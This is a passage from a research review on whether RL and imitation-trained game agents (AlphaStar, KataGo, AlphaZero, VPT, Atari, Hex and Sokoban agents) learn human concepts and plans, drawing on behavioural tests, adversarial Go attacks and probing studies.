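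Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, and that training could eventually find it. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which was trained through self-play, whereas DeepMind (2017) had first trained earlier versions of AlphaGo on human games. AlphaGo Zero's network plays Go at a professional level even without tree search, and it plays well in positions that never came up in training. Christiano asked how this differs from the causal reasoning that AlphaStar supposedly lacked.

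Another commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero's network, unlike AlphaStar's, had learned from the results of a search. Search gives an agent practice against crude tricks that never appear in serious games because serious players defeat them easily. Christiano answered that AlphaGo Zero trained only on positions from the games it actually played. He thought search made learning faster, perhaps ten times faster, but didn't change what a network could learn.

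One reader suspected that the trapped units came from the imitation-only version, which would not be expected to recover from such a mistake. Another reader found the game among the replays DeepMind had published of the middle version. So 27 days of reinforcement learning, enough to reach the top 0.5% of players, had not removed the error. The first reader accepted the example and admitted to having overestimated the RL agent.

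One commenter wrote that AlphaStar watched for approaching units but never inspected the enemy's buildings, which is what StarCraft players usually mean by scouting. The commenter withdrew this claim after an interview with two members of the AlphaStar team. AlphaStar does look for particular buildings early in the game, though it is worse at scouting than at other things.

A newer version of AlphaStar later beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four games out of five. After that, orthonormal withdrew a suggestion that DeepMind had given up on StarCraft, but kept the criticism of AlphaStar's reasoning. In the game it lost, AlphaStar had built units suited to stopping an early attack, and it kept building the same units while Serral's late-game army destroyed them.

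Another example from the discussion shows how an agent can learn the parts of a plan without its purpose. Terran players often block the entrance to their base with supply depots, buildings that they can lower to let their own units pass and raise to keep enemies out. AlphaStar put depots in front of its base and raised them when attacked, but they didn't form a complete wall, and it raised them after the enemy had run in. Imitation could easily produce this, since human players place and raise depots but the recordings don't include their reasons.

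These examples suggest that AlphaStar didn't consistently understand what buildings are for. They don't show that it never took consequences into account, because people post funny mistakes and leave out most of the good play. Spectators can also be unsure whether a habit is clever. AlphaStar built more workers than human players do, and some people thought it had discovered that the extra workers help a player survive raids. According to a later comment, no professional had copied it for that purpose in 1,003 games of a leading league.

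### Chess and Go in strange positions

Later work on chess supports Christiano's main point. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks trained to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would score each legal move. The largest played at grandmaster level against people, without search, and did well on positions it had not seen. However, its training scores came from Stockfish's search, so this result doesn't fully resolve the objection about where the skill came from.

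How far such skill extends depends on how the new positions differ from those seen in training. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best move, without reinforcement learning. They removed from the training data every position that can only arise after a pawn has been promoted, such as one with three white queens, and then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones.

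| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed combinations of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Starting positions with the back row shuffled (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The Chess960 figure in the last column makes the play look worse than it is, because an opening position usually has several good moves. The rules carried over almost completely, but strategy carried over only partly. In the puzzles with removed combinations, every illegal move moved a pinned piece, which has to keep shielding the king. There were only 4 such errors in 342 positions that contained a pin.

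Results from whole games were similar. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last. The network had never trained for Black's goal in Horde, which is to capture all of White's pieces, yet it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. This suggests that it had learned something useful about the value of capturing pieces, but not enough to play the new game well.

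The network's rating on the chess site Lichess was about the same in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, and so lose as much as the network does when the starting position is shuffled. Stockfish, by contrast, searches for its moves in the same way in both games. A transfer score can therefore depend on the opponent as well as the agent.

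In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a much larger weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary to defeat it. KataGo learns through self-play and combines a network with tree search. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger in time and loses the whole ring.

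The adversary won all 1,048 test games against KataGo playing without search. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. But amateurs can beat the adversary. Human experts can learn its strategy and use it to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs.

These losses are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Christiano's example. Even without search, KataGo's network plays about as well as top professionals, and most positions in its games are new to it. Yet it lost every game to an opponent that amateurs beat. The commenter who worried about tricks had described this kind of weakness three years earlier, though search protected against it less than the comment implied.

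Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added encircling positions to its self-play training. The program stopped losing to the original adversary, but a retrained adversary won 92% of games. A version from May 2024 still lost 56% of games to a newer encircling attack, while examining 65,536 positions per move.
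- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version beat the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing budget, won 81% of games against it. This fell to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. The new program lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it.

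KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge a group's safety from local patterns, which fail on large rings. The transformer in the third test also lost, so the convolutional design isn't the whole cause.

A human player sees the attacks as variations on one idea. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent the ring shape, which amateurs learn easily. This fits well with the finding that each defence worked against known rings but not new ones. But KataGo's network might instead detect the ring and misjudge its safety, and we can't tell which from its moves. All the programs in these experiments learned by self-play, so the results don't show whether starting from human games would help. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, could make programs more robust.

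### Familiar games made easier

When an agent does badly in an unfamiliar position, the position may just be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making games easier. They took agents trained on Atari video games by reinforcement learning alone and tested them on simplified versions of those games.

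The clearest example is Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that RL agents used the opponent's paddle to decide where to move. In the altered game, the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. This doesn't make the game harder for a player who watches the ball, but the agents' scores fell.

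Heat maps of what influenced the agents' choices hadn't shown this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would have thought the agents were following the game sensibly.

About 130 people each practised one of 15 games, then played the original and an easier or slightly altered version. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road, and the altered version stops all the cars. People did better on the changed version in 13 of the games, but IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, even though it kept more of its skill than the other agents that learned from the screen image.

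The comparison with people is uneven. The human players always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They also already knew what roads and cars are, and that they could walk past parked cars, whereas the agents had only ever seen one version of one game. The results are strong evidence that reward in a fixed game doesn't force an agent to learn the concepts people use for it, but much weaker evidence about agents that began by imitating people across many situations.

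In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can alter them more freely. They trained agents by RL on 15 of the games and again found that scores usually fell in the altered versions, including the simplified ones. Some agents failed when only the pictures of the objects changed.

Delfosse and colleagues warn that some alterations are not fair tests because they change the goal or the best strategy. This may apply to Kangaroo, where the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her baby but also earns points for punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that trained agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. If a researcher removes the monkeys, such an agent may score less because it has lost its main source of points. The researcher could tell from the lower score which goal the agent had learned, but not whether it could find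 its way to the baby.

### VPT, the Minecraft agent

VPT is closer to the agents at issue here because it learned by imitation first. OpenAI trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning for more than 230,000 hours of game time. Its task was to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes many steps, including chopping wood, building a crafting table, making better and better pickaxes, smelting iron and finding diamonds. VPT makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, finds diamonds in 20% and makes a diamond pickaxe in 2%.

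When VPT succeeds, it takes between 3 and 10 minutes, but it can look back at only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked how it keeps track of the task. Part of the answer may be that the screen shows its progress. For example, if VPT has a stone pickaxe and no iron one, it needs iron. But VPT also copes well when items are in unusual slots or in a part of the inventory that isn't on display, so the current frame alone is probably not enough.

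VPT is a transformer, and its attention mechanism sets how much each past frame contributes to the next action. The researchers found that it always gave weight to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier ones, such as a frame showing a message about a new stone pickaxe. They speculate that VPT uses these earlier frames to identify which stage it has reached.

With its memory erased at every step, VPT barely managed to chop a single log and couldn't craft anything. So it needs its short memory, perhaps to hold a plan, or perhaps for simpler things such as finishing a mouse movement.

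The researchers then set up some unusual situations. In the best-known one, they placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and used invisible blocks to keep it from running away. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. Killing a villager takes about 20 punches, so a single mistaken punch can't explain the deaths.

The confusion was only partial, since VPT evidently gave attacking the villager a lower probability than attacking a tree, even though it often did both. In front of a real tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let it attack only when the probability was at least 99%. It then left the villager alone, chopped down a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe, before getting stuck while trying to dig.

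In another test, VPT started with enough logs to make a crafting table. In most episodes, it used them and carried on with the task. In the first episode, though, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to chop trees, as an agent following a fixed routine might. When the researchers tried to film this behaviour, they needed more than 500 further episodes to see it again.

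They also put VPT in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore and gave it an iron pickaxe. The ore was worth 20 times as much reward as the tree, but VPT normally begins by chopping a tree. It chose the tree in the first episode and the ore in the second. From these two episodes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of choosing the ore runs from about 1% to 99%.

Jucys and colleagues treat such observations as anecdotes that mean little without hundreds or thousands of episodes. They also studied only one trained copy of VPT, and compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat". Another copy, trained from a different random start, might not attack the villager.

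### Success, blunders and a better test

Success doesn't prove that an agent has an abstraction, because different rules can lead to the same actions. In ordinary Pong, following the opponent's paddle works almost as well as following the ball. If two policies act alike in every situation that comes up, we can't distinguish them by ratings based on those situations. Success in a long game is weaker evidence than it seems, because the screen often shows what to do next. VPT could get through much of its task with rules such as "if there are logs and no crafting table, make one".

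A blunder doesn't prove that an agent lacks an abstraction either. An agent that treats a villager under leaves as a tree may be using a state abstraction that groups situations differently from the way people do. Chance also causes some blunders, because VPT picks its actions at random according to their probabilities. It acts 20 times a second, so an action with a probability of one in a thousand will occur about every 50 seconds. People also blunder when they have the relevant concept. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz.

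A pattern of behaviour over many episodes is better evidence than a single success or mistake. The most informative test of transfer would change the details that a routine depends on, without making the task harder or changing the best plan. Giving the agent free logs comes close to this. An agent that chops trees until it has enough wood should skip the chopping, because its end condition is already met, while an agent with a fixed opening routine should chop anyway. VPT usually skipped it, which is evidence for a subgoal rather than a fixed routine and deserves at least as much attention as the one odd episode.

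A researcher could strengthen the test by taking the wood away after VPT has collected it, or by putting logs in a chest where there are no trees. An agent with the subgoal "get wood" should collect more in the first case and open the chest in the second. If it did both reliably, a memorised sequence of actions would be a poor explanation. The agent would need to be familiar with chests already, or a failure might only mean that it hadn't learned to use them.

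Even then, the agent might be checking its inventory at every step instead of choosing a subgoal and sticking to it. To rule this out, we need a situation like the robot's corridor junction, where the right action depends on what happened earlier. For example, an agent looking for iron should walk past a cave it has already searched, even if the entrance looks the same as before. VPT has 6.4 seconds of memory, so it could hardly pass this test unless it had just left the cave.

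## Evidence from decoding concepts from network activity

An agent's play can be consistent with several accounts of what it tracks, so researchers also use probes to look for concepts in its internal activity.

### Go terms in two networks

Go players have many terms for what happens on the board, from simple patterns to vague ideas such as influence. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used these terms to probe two networks, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning.

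Their data came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer project in which stronger players commented on weaker players' games move by move. They used 9,524 games on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments of a median 14 words. They trained a probe for each of the 30 most common Go terms. Each probe used a network's activity in a position to predict whether the comment on that position contained the term.

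The imitation network had learned from 228,000 games and played like a strong amateur. The other network, ELF OpenGo, was an open-source self-play agent similar to AlphaGo Zero. Tomlin and colleagues also probed both networks for four board patterns that a simple rule can detect. A wall, for example, is a row of at least four adjacent stones of the same colour.

The score is the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. For a Go term, this is the chance that the probe's output is higher for a random position whose comment contains the term than for one whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

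| What the probe predicted | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Board patterns (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms in comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| *Pincer* (attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| *Ko* (repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| *Influence* (long-range effect of stones) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| *Sente* (the initiative) | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| *Up* (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

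The comments limit the scores for Go terms because commentators often leave out what both players can see, and they mention things that never happened in the game. "Up" also has everyday meanings, so a comment can contain the word without using it as a Go term.

As controls, Tomlin and colleagues tried to predict 60 ordinary words and probed an untrained copy of the imitation network. The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the ordinary words, and easier from the trained network than from the untrained one. But some ordinary words were also easy to predict. "Opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, probably because it tends to appear alongside certain Go concepts.

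The same problem could affect the Go terms. The three most predictable were *pincer*, *joseki* (a standard sequence of moves) and *fuseki* (the opening), which all apply mainly early in a game. A probe could do well on them just by detecting how many stones are on the board.

Across words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. The scores would probably correlate somewhat even if imitation and reinforcement learning led to different concepts, because a word's score also depends on how consistently commentators use it, which is the same for both networks. "Up", for example, would probably score badly with any Go network.

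The result about layers is more informative. Board patterns were easiest to decode from the early layers of both networks, and commentary terms from the later layers. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers encode abstractions like the ones in the comments. It also counts against the idea that the probes relied only on the number of stones, since that number is already available in the input.

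The study compared two separate networks rather than one agent before and after RL. ELF OpenGo was trained without imitation, and the networks differed in architecture, skill and inputs. The imitation network received the number of empty points next to each group of stones and explicit information about ko, while ELF OpenGo received part of the game's history. Tomlin and colleagues say these differences may explain why *ko*, *eye* and *atari* (a threat to capture) were easier to predict from ELF OpenGo.

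A language-model study came closer to the missing comparison, although that was not its aim. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied the probes unchanged to models derived from those four. They worked about as well after instruction tuning and after distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers. On the main test, the change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

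Tsatsos left out models trained by RL alone because their activity had hardly changed. For each prompt, the cosine similarity between the base model's activity and the RL model's was at least 0.9998, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. This fits the idea that RL leaves an imitated model's concepts in place. But it was a preliminary check on a few models, and it measured their activity on prompts, not while they were solving problems. It provides little evidence about an agent like AlphaStar, whose play changed greatly during RL.

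### Future objectives in OpenAI Five

Go commentary mostly describes the current position, whereas a plan concerns the future. In 2019, Raiman and colleagues tried to decode future events from the hidden state of OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 agent trained by self-play. The agent would have to store any lasting plan in its hidden state.

They trained small networks, which they called hidden state decoders, to predict events such as the destruction of a tower. These decoders have several layers, so they are more flexible than linear probes. Each one learned to output a number that is high when the event is close and low when it is distant or unlikely. The label at step $t$ follows the rule

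$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. Going backwards from the event, the labels are 1, γ, γ² and so on.

Raiman and colleagues set γ to 1 − 1/900. OpenAI Five takes about 7.5 steps a second, so an event 60 seconds away is about 450 steps away and has a label of $(1-1/900)^{450} \approx 0.6$. The label is about 0.78 for an event 30 seconds away and about 0.47 for one 90 seconds away.

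OpenAI trained the agent on 34-second slices of the game, without waiting for the game to finish. A tower might fall after the slice had ended, so nobody yet knew the right label. Raiman and colleagues therefore used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice in place of the missing $y_{t+1}$. RL algorithms use the same method to estimate future reward.

The decoders could identify upcoming objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and later versions of the agent allowed earlier predictions. In a test on 1,000 self-play games, predictions of the agent's own objectives were best after about 10,000 versions, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until version 56,000. The 30-to-90-second range is surprising because training passed error signals back through only 16 steps, or about two seconds of play.

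Raiman and colleagues also ran the decoders on OpenAI Five's matches against OG, the human world champions, in April 2019. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later OpenAI Five was about to carry it out. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower at the side of the enemy base. When an enemy hero came to defend it, the prediction disappeared.

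Raiman and colleagues call this evidence of planning, but it could also be forecasting. If five heroes are walking towards a tower, a spectator can predict an attack without knowing their plan. The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and the agent doesn't plan the enemy's attacks. It would be useful to compare these decoders with one given only the visible state of the game. If the hidden state allowed much better predictions, this would suggest that it contains information that the visible state doesn't, such as a chosen objective. Raiman and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so their results show that the hidden state contains information about events a minute away, but not that the agent has committed to causing them.

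### AlphaZero's chess concepts

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of how concepts develop during training. It looks for human chess concepts in an agent trained by self-play.

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. They took many concepts from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8, which scores features such as material, mobility and king safety, and wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they trained probes at every layer and at many points in the network's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. The probes were linear and sparse, with a penalty that pushed them to use only a small part of the network's activity.

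For concepts with a range of values, the score was

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-\hat{c})^2}{\sum (c-\bar{c})^2},$$

where $c$ is the true value, $\hat{c}$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ the average. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Many concepts were easy to decode from the trained network, including complicated ones. For example, the probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and they were more accurate in deeper layers. This suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, before the tree search begins.

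McGrath and colleagues also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's evaluation of each position from a weighted sum of human concepts, to see which concepts mattered to that evaluation. The weights, the probes and AlphaZero's choice of openings together give a rough timetable of its learning during the full run of a million training steps.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| From about 16,000 | Material begins to matter in AlphaZero's evaluation |
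| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to matter; many concepts become easier to decode |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard openings appear: four common replies to 1. e4 go from 20% of the probability to 80% |
| By 64,000 | Stockfish's overall score is decodable with $r^2$ above 0.75 |
| By 128,000 | The pieces have roughly their conventional relative values |

Playing strength rose over the same period. In games from chosen openings, the network was about 350 Elo points stronger after 64,000 training steps than after 32,000. Doubling the training again added about 120 to 150 points. So the largest measured gain in strength came while many concepts were becoming decodable. The timing doesn't show whether the concepts caused the improvement, because better play and more decodable concepts could both result from other changes in the network.

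Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training without having seen the other results. He read 100 games between each pair of versions and described how they differed. The version at 16,000 training steps misjudged material and lost it in exchanges. By 64,000 steps, it had a better sense of king safety, and by 128,000 it was better at judging which attacks would succeed.

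Kramnik's descriptions agree well with the timetable. This gives some support to the idea that people can put such abstractions into words, since an expert who watched only the games named several of the concepts found by measurement. But he described differences between versions, and nobody tested whether his descriptions would help a listener predict AlphaZero's moves.

### Using concepts in Hex

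In Hex, two players take turns filling the cells of a hexagonal grid, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style self-play agent on a 9-by-9 board. They took nine patterns from guides for human players and tested whether the network encoded each one and whether the agent used it.

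The simplest pattern is the bridge, which is two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other. Another is the dead cell, which can't affect the result whoever fills it, so playing there wastes a move.

For the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per pattern, some with the pattern and others with the same pieces placed at random. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way. The shuffled boards contain all the original information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. Probes usually detected the patterns more accurately on the original boards than on the shuffled ones, so the network had learned something about these patterns in particular.

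To test whether the agent used the patterns, they built positions in which it had to apply one or lose. For example, the opponent plays in one of the two open cells of a bridge, and the agent must reply in the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win.

The agent's behaviour began to improve about halfway through training, before the probes' accuracy did. The full agent, with its search, also passed the tests earlier than the network alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the winning replies first, and the network then learns the concepts because it is trained to match the search's choices. The agent's Elo rating and the probes' accuracy rose at around the same time.

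In this agent, the skill came before the encoded concept. AlphaStar and ordinary language models have no built-in search to learn from, so they would have to get their concepts from the behaviour they imitate or from RL itself. Concepts and skill might emerge in a different order in those systems.

The agent did worse with dead cells and a related pattern, captured cells. At the end of training, it still played useless moves in 25% of the tests. It may understand these patterns and still waste moves, because its reward depends only on winning, not on winning quickly. From one position where it was already certain to win, it took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. To avoid this problem, the tests for the other patterns used positions where a mistake loses the game.

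Passing those tests isn't conclusive either. In all of them, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that one cruder idea, blocking such chains, could explain the correct replies. But they note that the agent would still need the particular pattern to block, and that its results varied somewhat between patterns.

### Which layers encode which concepts

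Results from Hex and chess don't support the idea, which the Go study might suggest, that deeper layers always encode more abstract concepts. In Hex, a pattern that would win the game immediately was easiest to decode from the last layers, but the same pattern in a position where it could help only later was easiest to decode from the middle layers. In chess, McGrath and colleagues found that some concepts, including threats and differences in material, peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then declined.

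Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found an even clearer decline. They probed the grandmaster-level chess transformer that learned from Stockfish's scores and plays without search. Experts had labelled the test positions with six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. The best probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

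Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations, but a less dramatic explanation is possible. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a network may use a concept in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The last layers only have to produce a move or an evaluation, so they may no longer need to represent the reasons for it.

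Another way to study layers is to look at the moves they favour. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) does this for Leela, an open-source self-play chess program modelled on AlphaZero. It finds that preferences among Stockfish's concepts change erratically in the early layers and smoothly in the late ones.

### How much the probe contributes

In chess, Go and Hex, most of the concepts can be calculated from the board. A powerful enough probe could therefore learn to calculate them from the raw input, even if the network did nothing useful. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, a probe's accuracy is uninformative without a baseline to compare it with.

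Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some prefer the simplest probes, so that success can be attributed to the network rather than the probe. Others prefer the most powerful ones, because a weak probe can miss information that the network encodes. The studies of Go, chess and Hex used linear probes and added controls.

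| Control | Game | What it means if the main probe does better |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the raw board | Chess | The network has made the concept easier to read |
| Predict random numbers | Chess | The probe can't simply fit any labels |
| Probe an untrained network | Go | Training has added something |
| Predict ordinary words | Go | The result is partly specific to Go terms |
| Shuffle the board | Hex | The network's activity reflects patterns that matter in Hex |

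Together, these controls make it unlikely that the probes computed the concepts entirely by themselves instead of reading them from the network's activity. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI Five, because its decoders were more flexible and the main comparison was between earlier and later versions of the agent. That comparison shows that the hidden state gained usable information during training, but not how much of that information was already visible on the screen.

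McGrath and colleagues note that a probe may have found a *confounder*, a feature that tends to occur together with the concept, instead of the concept itself. None of the controls fully rules this out. Testing on new positions doesn't help if the two occur together there as well.

Later work has compared probes with stronger baselines that use only the input. Tsatsos tested probes for harmful requests against classifiers given only the words of the prompt. On prompts written so that alarming words also appeared in harmless requests, the probes beat the best of these classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On a second set of prompts, the lead was as small as 0.03 for one model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A study of game concepts could similarly compare its probes with a simple classifier given the number of pieces, the move number and other surface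 features.

Changing the test situations is another way to expose a confounder, though the result can be hard to interpret. Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on Chess960, which shuffles the starting order of the back row. The accuracy of their best method fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the network's reliance on memorised patterns. But the probes were also trained on ordinary positions, so they may have learned patterns that don't carry over to Chess960, even if the network's concepts do.

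A low score is also hard to interpret because, as *Excess Separability* explains, it shows only that a linear probe can't find the concept at that point in the network. Probes of AlphaZero did badly on many concepts that involve pawns, perhaps because there are usually many pawns on the board and a sparse probe can use only a little of the network's activity.

### People choose the concepts

Probing can detect only the concepts that researchers think to test. The Go study chose its terms by how often commentators used them, which reduces the influence of the researchers' preferences but still limits the search to human vocabulary. If AlphaZero had an important concept with no human name, probing for a list of concepts taken from Stockfish would miss it.

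McGrath and colleagues learned from what their concepts left out by examining the positions where the probe made its largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe predicted a much better score for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's human-made evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search will deal with them, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

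They also broke the network's activity down into 36 recurring components per layer, without using any list of concepts. Some were easy to interpret, such as one that showed how many enemy pieces could move to each square and another that showed possible diagonal moves. But most components in the later layers remained unexplained. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends this approach to Leela, looking for features that distinguish good lines of play from worse ones.

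Such methods help find concepts, but people still have to name them. A good test of such a concept is whether people can learn it, as in the later experiments with AlphaZero and chess grandmasters.

### Encoded but unused

The hardest objection to probing is that an encoded concept may play no part in the agent's choices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the concept may be left over from earlier processing.

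In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies that follow written instructions in simulated scenes containing several objects. In training, each scene usually came with one instruction, such as picking up the tomato sauce. For the test, they kept the scene the same and asked for a different object that the robot could see and reach.

The robot went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13%. Two of the policies also controlled real robots, with similar results. Yet when Jiang and colleagues probed these two policies, they could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the network's activity.

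The probes' success is unsurprising, since they used the activity at the words of the instruction, which name the object. The instruction also affected the policies' behavior, because replacing it with a random sentence lowered their success in every set of tasks. But the familiar scene still determined which object they picked up.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the two probed policies before and after fine-tuning on the robot tasks. The probes were just as accurate afterwards, but the network activity had become organised more by scene and less by requested object. Equally accurate probes before and after RL therefore wouldn't show that an agent still uses its concepts in the same way.

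The game studies partly answer this objection. In chess, human concepts helped to predict AlphaZero's evaluations, but they could do so even if the network didn't use them to calculate those evaluations. The Hex tests are stronger because the agent had to make the move that the concept calls for. However, Lovering and colleagues didn't check whether the agent makes mistakes on the same boards where the probe fails to detect the concept, and they say they haven't established a causal link.

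To show that an agent uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept and watch what the agent does. Changing the board often changes other concepts too. McGrath and colleagues describe a queen that stands between an enemy piece and its own king. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so two concepts change at once. Researchers can instead change the network's activity directly, as others later did with agents that play chess and Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle in which *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes. But the altered activity may be unlike anything the network normally produces, and the agent's behaviour may then become incoherent.

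## Evidence from altering plans inside the network

Researchers have altered plans inside a network most thoroughly in agents that play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

### A three-part test for planning

AI researchers usually say that an agent plans if it uses an explicit model of its environment to compare the results of different actions. Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that has no such model, so in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* they needed a definition that doesn't mention one. They say that an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

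1. It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates the plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

An agent that always walked a memorised route would have a plan and act on it without evaluating it. The OpenAI Five decoders provide evidence only about whether an agent has a plan.

The Sokoban agent learned entirely by reinforcement learning, with no imitation stage. Sokoban is a single-player game, so there was no self-play either. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 0.01 at every step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

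Its network uses a recurrent design called DRC, and its memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 grid. The network makes three passes through all three layers before each move, and each pass is called a *tick*.

### Reading the plan

What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares around it, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square. They probed for two concepts at each square: the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either can also be "never". Because these values depend on what the agent does later, the researchers labelled the squares after it had finished each level.

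Each linear probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Its F1 score is 1 if the probe is perfect and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. For the four directions of box pushes, the probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 in layer 2. Probes given the same square of the board instead scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. A single square of the board contains little information about where a box will go, but even probes given a three-by-three block scored only 0.40 to 0.42.

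Bush and colleagues also looked for a plan stored as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". When they predicted the agent's action up to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire activity, their predictions were only a little better than those made from the board. The plan seems more like arrows drawn on a map than a list of instructions.

The researchers could draw these arrows at every tick and watch the plan develop. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. In one level, the arrows at first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have shut the agent out of part of the board. Within a few ticks, they showed a longer route that left the corridor open. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go round it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but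 not in others.

These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and they come from levels the researchers built by hand to make such changes visible. A less selective test measured how much thinking time the agent needs. In each level, one box stood beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target were at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. The researchers made the agent stand still for a number of steps before acting, which gave it three extra ticks per step.

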